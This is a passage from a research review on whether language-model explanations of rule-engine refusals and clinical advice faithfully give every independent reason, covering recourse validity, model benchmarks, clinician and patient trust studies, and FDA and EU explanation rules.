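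Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, describe a simple way to find such a reason. The software starts with all the facts and tries dropping each in turn, leaving a fact out if the remaining ones are still sufficient. This takes one check per fact, but it finds only one reason. If the software tries dropping the eGFR first, it ends with the angiogram, and vice versa. A designer who runs the procedure once therefore gives the language model only half of the explanation. In the access-control policy that Arunkumar and colleagues studied, 52% of possible requests had more than one minimal sufficient reason.

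### Recourse validity

Arunkumar, whose study of refusals of benefits and computer access came up earlier, calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while everything else, including the person's request, stays the same. If the request could change too, a patient in the metformin case could reverse the decision by asking for a different drug.

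A short theorem shows when an explanation passes. Provided that the request itself doesn't force a refusal, an explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one fact, other than the request, from every minimal sufficient reason. The proof has two halves:

- Suppose the explanation misses one reason entirely. Changing the cited facts then leaves that reason intact. Its facts force the decision whatever the other facts are, so the decision stands.
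- Suppose the explanation cites at least one fact from every reason. Without the cited facts, no reason is complete, so the remaining facts don't force the decision. Some values of the cited facts must therefore lead to a different one.

Arunkumar presents this as a restatement of older work. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the minimal sets of facts whose change can reverse a decision are the minimal hitting sets of its minimal sufficient reasons, meaning the minimal sets that contain at least one fact from every such reason. Anyone who has all the answers to "why?" can therefore work out all the answers to "why not?", and the reverse is also true. In a small example from *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), a decision has a single reason made of two facts, so changing either fact is enough to reverse it.

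The metformin patient's two pieces of advice show how much depends on whether the reasons overlap.

| Advice | Minimal sufficient reasons | Smallest sets of facts whose change can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold metformin | eGFR; angiogram | eGFR and angiogram together |
| Suggest insulin | eGFR, HbA1c and no recorded contraindication; angiogram, HbA1c and no recorded contraindication | HbA1c; the contraindication entry; eGFR and angiogram together |

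In general, one true reason is enough only if it shares a fact with every other reason. An explanation that gives one of the two reasons for suggesting insulin in full passes the test, because both include the HbA1c, and lowering it below 9% would end the suggestion. The two reasons for withholding metformin share no facts, so an explanation that gives only one of them, even in full, fails.

A second reason is easy to miss, even for experts. In Ignatiev and colleagues' main example, a program predicts that someone will read any short item unless it is a follow-up by an unknown author. For a short, new item by a known author, they give "short and new" as the only minimal sufficient reason, but "short and by a known author" is also one. Their own theorem implies that if there were only one reason, changing "new" to "follow-up" would reverse the prediction, but the prediction stays the same.

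### How 20 models explained refusals

Arunkumar tested language models on seven rule systems. Four control access to documents, code and computing clusters. The other three decide eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and federal student aid. Each system is small enough for a program to check every possible case and find all the minimal sufficient reasons.

In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact bars admission. The model Gemma-4-12B explained that the assets were over $100,000 and cited the right regulation. If the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

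An analysis of the rules alone found that in six of the seven systems, 95% to 100% of refusals with several reasons could not be reversed by acting on just one of them. The exception was a set of permissions for a code repository, where all the reasons involve the person's role and acting on any one of them was always enough.

The main test used 420 refusals, half of them with several reasons. Each of 20 models received the request, the rules and the decision, but not the list of reasons, and wrote two to four sentences for an audit log. Across this prompt and its variations, the models wrote 141,750 explanations. Another model listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program worked out whether changing them could reverse the refusal. When a person listed the facts instead for 200 explanations, the verdict was the same in 95% of them.

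These are the results for some of the models on the refusals with several reasons.

| Model | Gives a reason that the rules applied | Recourse-valid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 88% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 31% |
| Qwen3-14B | 92% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 96% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 99% |

The two columns are almost unrelated. Qwen3-14B gave a true reason more often than GPT-6.1 Sol did, but a person acting on its explanation would have been refused again more than half the time. Arunkumar measured the relationship with AUROC, the chance that a measure scores a recourse-valid explanation above one that is not. Guessing gives 0.5. On refusals with a single reason, whether the small open models gave a true reason predicted recourse very well (0.93). On refusals with several reasons, it did no better than guessing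 across all 20 models (0.49), and two other measures of correctness scored 0.48. The number of facts an explanation cited predicted recourse better (0.75).

Even an explanation that gives one reason in full isn't safe. Of 17,859 that did so, 37% would have left the person refused.

### Refusals with four or more reasons

The more independent reasons there are, the more an explanation has to include. The table gives the average share of recourse-valid explanations.

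| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning turned on | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

When a refusal has two reasons, as in the metformin example, a frontier model would nearly always pass. When it has four or more, a valid explanation has to cover about 4.5 facts on average, and even the frontier models fail on one explanation in six. The last row covers only 34 refusals, though, and the frontier models ran with little reasoning effort. When Arunkumar reran three of them on these refusals at high effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 93% and GPT-6 Luna 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only 78%.

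In a separate experiment with an invented policy for AI agents, five open models tended to pick the same reason when they gave only one. They most often chose a rule about sending data to unknown internet domains, and Arunkumar attributes this to the rule's salience. Reversing the order of the rules raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of recourse-valid explanations from 32% to 65% without changing any decisions. In a hospital, models might likewise mention a scan due tomorrow rather than a routine blood result, in which case the hospital's explanations would keep omitting the blood result.

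### Asking a judge whether the advice would work

Three LLM judges received the rules, the case and the explanation. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated whether the reasons were true and whether changing exactly the facts given as reasons would get the request allowed.

| Judge | AUROC when asked whether the reasons are true | AUROC when asked whether acting on them would work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
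| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 for having true reasons, which is reasonable because most of the reasons were true. To decide whether a reason is enough to act on, a judge has to work through the rules again with the facts changed, and a strong judge can do this. Zhao and colleagues found judges close to chance at spotting incomplete reasoning even with detailed instructions, so asking the narrower question seems to matter a great deal. But Qwen3.8-27B did poorly on it, and nobody could have known which judges to trust without the exact answers. A hospital with a rule engine can compute those answers by rerunning the engine, so it has little need for a judge for this purpose.

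### What made the explanations better

Arunkumar tried the widest range of prompts on three small models. The table gives the share of recourse-valid explanations for refusals with several reasons.

| Prompt | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, two to four sentences | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Say exactly what would need to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| Write to the person, at any length | 59% | 37% | 53% |
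| Name every rule that causes the refusal | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| Default, plus the smallest change that would work | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| Default, plus a list of every reason | 98% | Over 99% | 87% |

Asking what would need to change didn't help, although it is the obvious prompt for this problem. Asking for every rule improved all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Reasoning also helped, raising four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%.

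Zhao and colleagues gained only about two points from a similar instruction to cover everything, probably because the tasks differ. Their models were already reasoning at length and had to state every condition with its rule and evidence. The models explaining refusals were limited to a few sentences and left out whole reasons, which is easier to fix with an instruction.

Supplying the reasons worked best, which supports giving a language model the full derivation, but only if the derivation contains every reason. VERDICT's pivotal conditions resemble the smallest change in the table, which worked less well than the full list. Even with the full list, Llama-3.1-8B failed 13% of the time. Withholding the rules hurt the strongest open model, Gemma-4-31B, the most, and it fell from 97% to 58%.

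### Following the advice as written

Recourse validity is a lenient standard because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would reverse the advice. An explanation could cite both the eGFR and the angiogram, then suggest postponing the angiogram. It would pass because a higher eGFR and no angiogram would together reverse the advice, even though postponing the angiogram alone would not.

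Arunkumar tested the suggestions by having a model extract the exact changes each explanation proposed and a program apply them. When the three small models had to say what would need to change, their suggestions reversed the refusal 17% to 21% of the time. Even among their recourse-valid explanations, the suggestions worked in only 59% to 64%. Thirteen models also wrote directly to the person. Depending on the model, 37% to 95% of these explanations were recourse-valid, but the advice worked in only 8% to 56%. Nobody checked the extracted changes by hand, so these figures are less certain than the others.

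In a further experiment, six language models acted as readers and chose which facts they would change. They chose facts that dealt with every reason in 1% to 4% of trials when given one true reason, compared with 11% to 96% when given all the reasons. Human readers may behave differently, but they also couldn't know about a reason they weren't given.

### How often clinical reasons overlap

None of the seven systems is clinical. The problem matters in medicine only if patients often have several independent reasons for the same advice. The best available figures on how often they do come from clinical trials, whose entry criteria work like exclusion rules.

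Marchesi, Ambrosini and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Eligibility for FLAURA, FLAURA2, and MARIPOSA*, checked 135 lung cancer patients in Milan against the eligibility criteria of three trials. FLAURA would have excluded 94 of them, and 41 of those (44%) failed more than one criterion. For the other two trials, the shares were 51% and 52%. One patient failed five of MARIPOSA's criteria. A patient told only about a missing tissue sample might have had a biopsy to supply it, then been turned away for a heart condition.

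Reasons seem to overlap less in other records. In *Opportunities for Participation in Randomized Controlled Trials for Patients with Multiple Myeloma*, 84% of the patients whom second-line trials would have excluded had only one reason for exclusion. *Pharmacological management of acute myocardial infarction* covers heart attack patients in Rio de Janeiro in 1997. Of the 198 with a reason not to receive clot-dissolving drugs, 20 had two or more. Doctors may have stopped writing reasons down after the first, so the count of 20 could be too low.

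The benefit systems had more overlap than any of these. About 70% of refusals for food assistance and 95% of those for student aid had several reasons. But those percentages count every possible combination of facts once, including ones that few real applicants have. A clinical rule engine would probably produce fewer failures overall than the study did, and most of them would affect the patients with the most health problems.

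### Facts that nobody can change

A benefits applicant wants the refusal reversed, but a patient wants to be well, and reversing the advice may not help with that. Cancelling a needed angiogram to stay on metformin, for example, would be a bad choice. In medicine, recourse validity is more useful as a test of whether the reader will know what has to be different before the advice changes. This matters even if the patient does nothing, because some reasons, such as an angiogram scheduled for tomorrow, go away by themselves.

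Applicants cannot change some other reasons for refusal, such as citizenship or an earlier conviction. Arunkumar also counted the refusals that applicants could not reverse because of such facts. These made up 45% of possible refusals with several reasons for food assistance, 70% for student aid and 86% for public housing. Age would be a similar barrier in many clinical rules. If a trial excludes an 82-year-old for age and poor fitness, an explanation that gives both reasons and suggests exercise would wrongly imply that getting fitter could make the patient eligible. It would be more helpful to explain that no change the patient could make would be enough. The study did not measure whether models' explanations included this.

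A low eGFR is harder to classify. It may recover if the patient was dehydrated, but probably won't after years of kidney disease. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) argues that what people can change varies from person to person, and that someone may be able to change either of two things but not both together. A hospital would therefore need to label some facts separately for each patient.

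Facts can also affect one another. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of a lender that considers income and time in the current job. An applicant who changes jobs to raise their income resets their time in the job, and may be refused again. The metformin patient's two reasons are also linked, because contrast can injure the kidneys. An eGFR from before the scan may no longer hold afterwards, so the guidelines call for another measurement.

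### How many reasons to give

Listing every reason can introduce errors and overwhelm the reader. When Arunkumar asked the small open models for every rule, they cited 4.6 facts on average, up from 3.3, and for ten of the 11 models a smaller share of those facts belonged to any real reason. Barocas and colleagues note that an explanation covering every feature of a large model would overwhelm people, and that US lenders in practice give no more than four reasons for refusing credit. But if five independent rules each bar a loan, an applicant who deals with all four stated reasons will still be refused under the fifth.

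One compromise is to offer a choice of changes. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) suggests that several different changes that would reverse a decision will often be more informative than the single closest one. This approach suits the suggestion of insulin, which any one of three changes could end, but doesn't help with the advice on metformin, where both facts have to change together.

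The theorem sets a minimum length, since an explanation needs only one fact from each independent reason. "We suggest insulin because your HbA1c is 9.4%" is recourse-valid, but it leaves out the assumption about contraindications, so it doesn't prompt the patient to mention an allergy. In the study, 23% of recourse-valid explanations were incomplete in some way. An explanation that cites every fact in the record will also always pass the test, so a hospital would need to combine the test with claim matching, which can find the unnecessary facts.

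For a patient, it seems sensible to shorten each reason before dropping any. A kidney specialist may want the threshold and the date of the test, whereas the patient can manage with a clause for each reason. When there are too many even for that, Arunkumar recommends at least stating that more than one reason applies. That warning doesn't tell anyone what to change, but it would stop a patient from assuming that one cancelled appointment settles the matter. For two reasons there is room to be explicit:

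> Please stop metformin for two separate reasons: your kidney result is too low, and tomorrow's scan uses a dye. If the scan is cancelled, you still need to stay off metformin because of your kidneys.

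## What clinicians and patients do with explanations, and what the law requires

An unfaithful explanation does less harm when its readers notice the fault. For example, if the metformin patient's explanation mentions only the contrast, a doctor who reads it and remembers the eGFR can correct it. No published experiment has measured how many clinicians or patients catch errors planted in explanations of a rule engine's advice. The closest evidence comes from diagnosis, where a model's opinion can be wrong as well as its explanation.

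### Right diagnosis, wrong explanation

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Every case had a short history and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4 output as, respectively, a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

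The step-by-step group scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI, and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw a diagnosis alone. GPT-4's output was also correct slightly more often when it included step-by-step reasoning (80% of cases compared with 75%). The group's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but it was no longer significant in the cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or wrong.

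The next table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, or as its first choice when it gave a list.

| What GPT-4 got right | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis only | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Explanation only | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Neither | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

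The second row most closely resembles a rule engine that gives sound advice with a faulty explanation. With step-by-step text, radiologists agreed with a correct diagnosis about as often when the explanation was wrong as when it was right. The study recorded their diagnoses but not their opinions of the text, so they may have noticed the bad reasoning and agreed anyway because of what they saw on the scan. In the other two formats, agreement was lower when the explanation was wrong, although the rows cover different cases. A hospital that monitored only how often doctors override the engine could therefore miss many bad explanations.

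Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians detect a model's mistakes. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses less often with the step-by-step text (30.4%) than with the list of five, but about as often as with a bare diagnosis and a wrong explanation (30.6%), so there is little sign that the reasoning itself exposed the errors.

"Correct" in this study also meant medically correct, so an accurate remark about lactic acidosis would have counted even if it had nothing to do with the decision.

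### How lay readers and doctors respond to a fluent reason

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied a setup more like a rule engine with a language model attached. An image classifier made the diagnosis, then GPT-4V, a language model that can also read images, wrote reasons for it. The classifier was a neural network, so it gave no derivation for GPT-4V to restate, and GPT-4V had to find reasons that fitted the prediction. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

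In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether the mark was a harmless mole or melanoma, a skin cancer. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two. Participants saw its prediction with one of four kinds of support. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

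| Support | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations made people follow the classifier more, whether it was right or wrong. Because it was usually right, overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. In one case, the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves. GPT-4V rarely invented a feature. More often, it cited a real warning sign that was only partly present or hard to see, and a lay reader has little means of telling that such a sign is weak.

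When the classifier was wrong, the written explanations also weakened the link between how sure people were and how often they were right. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people became more confident in their wrong answers and found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This is worrying because the automatic checks in the industrial monitoring system described earlier let vague explanations through.

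The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whichever kind of support they had. Xu and colleagues describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall". Zewe quotes the lead author's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay reader uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

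The physicians' resistance may be weaker than it looks. Their first diagnosis, made before they saw any AI output, was right only 11.5% of the time. Swapping one wrong diagnosis for another doesn't lower a doctor's accuracy, so the experiment could have missed many cases of misplaced trust. To separate the effect of expertise from that of the task's difficulty, the researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the classifier was. This supports the idea that experience protects against wrong AI advice, but *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) cites a study of mammograms in which wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience.

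In half of the study's conditions, participants saw the AI output before making their own diagnosis. With written explanations, seeing the output first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points, a larger increase than with any other kind of support. A warning about metformin may well reach a doctor who has not yet thought about the patient's kidneys and so has no earlier judgement to check the text against.

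It is also unclear how much explanations help clinicians. The physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation, but the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists did 2.8 points better with an explanation than with the AI's output alone.

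### What a citation adds

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers catch errors when a text names its sources. The study used CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and then answers with citations. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone and then with CORA's answer and sources. They also judged whether each source supported the answer, and were told to do this regardless of whether they thought the answer was right.

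The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, a physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

The numbers are small, and the support wasn't randomly assigned, so a doctor already half convinced by the answer might have read the sources more generously. The result still matters for the proposal to print a rule's medical background beside the derivation, with a reference to the guideline. A real section number shows that the guideline exists and perhaps that it mentions lactic acidosis, but not that the engine applied the right limit or that the text reports every reason. It may also make a busy reader less likely to check.

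In an older and smaller study, *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), a language model explained diagnoses that doctors or another model had already made, much as it would explain a rule engine's decisions. The explanations made three experienced doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses, although between 5% and 30% of the model's outputs contained errors. The clinician who preferred VERDICT's explanations even for some wrong decisions fits this pattern.

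### Why four physicians rejected if-then rules

*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) might seem to count against explaining decisions by rules at all. The researchers showed mock-ups of a screen to four physicians and four nurses from intensive care. The planned software would recommend ventilator settings using a learned model too complex to read, and one panel would give simplified if-then rules that approximated how the model reached a recommendation.

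Three of the four physicians found the panel clear and visually appealing. All four considered it unsuitable for clinical work and wanted it removed. Three of them wrote of a false sense of security. The group gave three reasons:

- The panel would suggest that the system was simpler than it really was.
- Less experienced staff could learn rules from it that nobody had validated.
- Explaining that the rules were only an approximation would take extra effort.

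All three reasons apply only when the displayed rules differ from the model that decides. R1 to R4 are the engine's decision procedure, so showing them does not make the engine look simpler than it is. A pharmacist can review the rules in advance, and the display needs no warning that the real system works differently.

The objection applies again if a language model rewrites the rules carelessly. A nurse who reads that "the kidney result and the contrast together rule out metformin" may learn a rule that the hospital does not have. The text is an unvalidated approximation of the engine, as the physicians feared, and it is more misleading than their panel because everyone knows that the engine runs on rules. The objection also applies to a system like MedDEx, where rules produce a shortlist and the model chooses from it.

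The two professions wanted different amounts of detail. For the panel listing the software's inputs, the physicians chose the fullest version, with each value and the time someone recorded it, and they wanted to judge for themselves whether a value was out of date. The nurses chose the shortest version and wrote comments such as "More is less." For the metformin patient, the physicians' preference suggests giving the date of the eGFR as well as the number. A six-week-old 27 is a faithful reason for the advice and possibly a poor guide to the patient's kidneys today. (With eight participants and no working software, the study can suggest what such readers want, but not how they would behave.)

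### What each reader can check

A clinician usually has the chart and can look up the guideline, while a patient often has only the letter. But the patient knows some things that aren't in the chart.

| Error in the text | What a clinician can check | What a patient can check |
|---|---|---|
| "Because you are over 75" (no rule mentions age) | The guideline or the list of rules | Their own age, but not whether the rule exists |
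| The low eGFR is missing | The laboratory results | A copy of the result, if they have one and know the limit |
| "You have no contraindication to insulin" | The blank entry in the chart | Their own memory of an allergy |
| The eGFR limit is given as 45 | The guideline | Nothing |

The third row is the only case where the patient may be able to check the explanation better than the doctor. A doctor who opens the chart sees only that nobody has recorded a contraindication, but the patient may remember a severe reaction. An explanation that presents the missing information as a finding discourages the patient, who is the only reader able to correct it.

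Clinicians can check an explanation against the chart and the guideline, but neither shows what the engine used. If someone had mistyped R1's limit as 60, the model might still write "below 30" because many of its training texts about metformin give that limit. For a patient with an eGFR of 27, that sentence agrees with the chart and the guideline, so the doctor has no reason to suspect that the engine is also stopping metformin for people with an eGFR of 55. If each sentence linked to its step in the derivation, a doctor who followed the link could find the error in seconds.

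### Testing whether patients understand

Lay readers in the dermatology experiment had to classify a photograph, so their scores reflect whom they trusted rather than what they understood. A readability formula doesn't measure understanding either. It would rate "Stop metformin because of your scan" as very easy to read, even though the sentence doesn't tell the patient why the scan matters.

Ankolekar argues for judging an explanation by whether patients can use it, rather than whether they received it. Between 22% and 58% of people in the EU report difficulty finding, understanding or using health information, and more technical detail can lead patients to give up and defer to the doctor. Ankolekar suggests that patients should come away knowing the system's recommendation, its confidence level, its main limitations and the alternatives. Researchers can test this by asking patients about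 these points afterwards.

That list was written with statistical models in mind. For a rule engine, the confidence score matters less and the conditions matter more. After reading the letter, the metformin patient could answer three questions:

- If the scan is cancelled, should you start taking metformin again? (No, because of the kidney result.)
- Has anyone confirmed that insulin is safe for you? (No, the notes simply don't mention a problem.)
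- Have you been told to start insulin? (No, the team is considering it.)

The first question tests recourse validity in practice rather than on paper. A hospital would still have to check the text against the derivation, because patients' answers don't show whether an explanation is faithful. A letter that read "Never take metformin again, because you are over 75" would lead most patients to answer the first question correctly, even if the engine never used that reason. A faithful letter full of unexplained abbreviations could leave patients unable to answer any of the three questions correctly.

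### The US condition that a clinician can review the basis

US law does not require clinical software to include faithful explanations, but it gives developers a reason to provide them. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that lets clinicians check its recommendations can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency interprets this exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued earlier that month.

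Software has to meet four criteria to be exempt:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

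The metformin warning probably meets the first three. FDA treats a single laboratory result as medical information, and its examples of acceptable software include a warning that a patient with asthma should not receive certain beta-blockers. The insulin suggestion is less certain to meet them, because FDA expects a choice of options unless only one is clinically appropriate. R4 only suggests insulin, but if the language model regularly writes "you must start insulin", the software begins to look as if it directs treatment, which could affect its legal position.

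For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends describing the software's inputs, logic and supporting evidence in plain language, and showing what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing data. It says it also helps to show clearly how the logic "was applied for the patient", such as how the patient's data matched a guideline's criteria. In an FDA example that passes, the software's output is close to a good derivation in words. It lists treatment options for kidney failure, describes how the patient's information fits the guideline's criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record.

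Two further examples fail. One program lists follow-up options after a mammogram but does not show which variables most influenced the list. The other ranks treatments for depression without identifying the studies that best matched the patient or the warnings on the drugs' labels. Both fail even though they properly state their purpose and users, so general background about the software is not enough.

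An explanation that misstates the rules would fall short of these recommendations. If it omits the eGFR, the doctor sees only half of the basis to review. An invented rule about age would have the doctor reviewing something the software did not use. Reporting a blank entry as "no contraindication" would hide the kind of unknown that FDA wants displayed.

One bad paragraph would not necessarily end the exemption, because the criterion concerns what the software is intended to do, and FDA accepts other ways of meeting it. A developer could print the derivation beside the model's text and argue that the clinician can review the basis there. This layout would fit FDA's advice to put the most important information first and offer further detail on request. But a developer who knew that the text often left out reasons, and offered nothing else, would find it hard to argue that the software was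 meant to support independent review. Losing the exemption would not make the software illegal, but FDA could then regulate it as a device.

The FDA also mentions that some developers may need usability testing. The radiology results suggest that such testing could miss the problem, since participants found all the formats about equally helpful regardless of their content.

In FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA has still not defined when a decision is time-critical. A professional probably has time to read six steps before a scan the next morning, but may not before a scan in ten minutes.

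None of this covers a letter that the software sends straight to the patient. FDA counts software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, however well it explains its recommendations, though the agency chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk kinds. If the model only drafts the letter and a clinician checks and sends it, the software may count as supporting the clinician, who is then the only safeguard against an omitted reason.

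### The EU right to an explanation

The European Union's AI Act gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation using an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

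Ankolekar treats this as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations. Article 86 is narrower, covering only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The annex covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and includes systems for emergency patient triage. Software that is high-risk because it is a medical device, or part of one, is classified under a separate route and falls outside Article 86. A hospital system that gives metformin advice would most likely be in that second group.

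The rule engine might not be covered by the EU AI Act. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, but includes systems that infer conclusions from encoded knowledge. R1 to R4 could plausibly count as either. A language model is certainly AI, but one that only writes the letter has no part in the decision, and Article 86 applies to decisions based on an AI system's output.

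The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not fill the gap either. Ankolekar explains that the safeguards in Article 22 apply to decisions made solely by automated means, and in most clinical settings a doctor formally decides. The doctor's involvement is meant to protect the patient, but it weakens the patient's claim to an explanation.

The date from which the right to an explanation applies is also open to dispute. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives new starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the rules on Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those on AI built into regulated products, which include medical devices. But the amended *Article 113* applies the Act in general from 2 August 2026 and postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The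 right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX, so on that wording it is already in force. However, the postponed sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so an organisation could argue that no Annex III system yet counts as high-risk.

Where the right does apply, an explanation that misstates the rules would probably not satisfy it. The article doesn't use the word "accurate", but it entitles the person to the main elements of the decision. An invented reason is not an element of the decision, and leaving out a second independent ground for refusal would surely omit a main element. A smaller omission might be acceptable. Leaving out an assumption about missing information is harder to judge. If a benefits office refused someone because the file contained no proof of address, the missing proof would be the main element, and a letter saying the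 person "has no address" would misreport it.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes the more practical standard that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. By that standard, a true explanation that gives only one of two grounds for a refusal can fail as badly as a false one, because people can't challenge a ground they haven't been told about.
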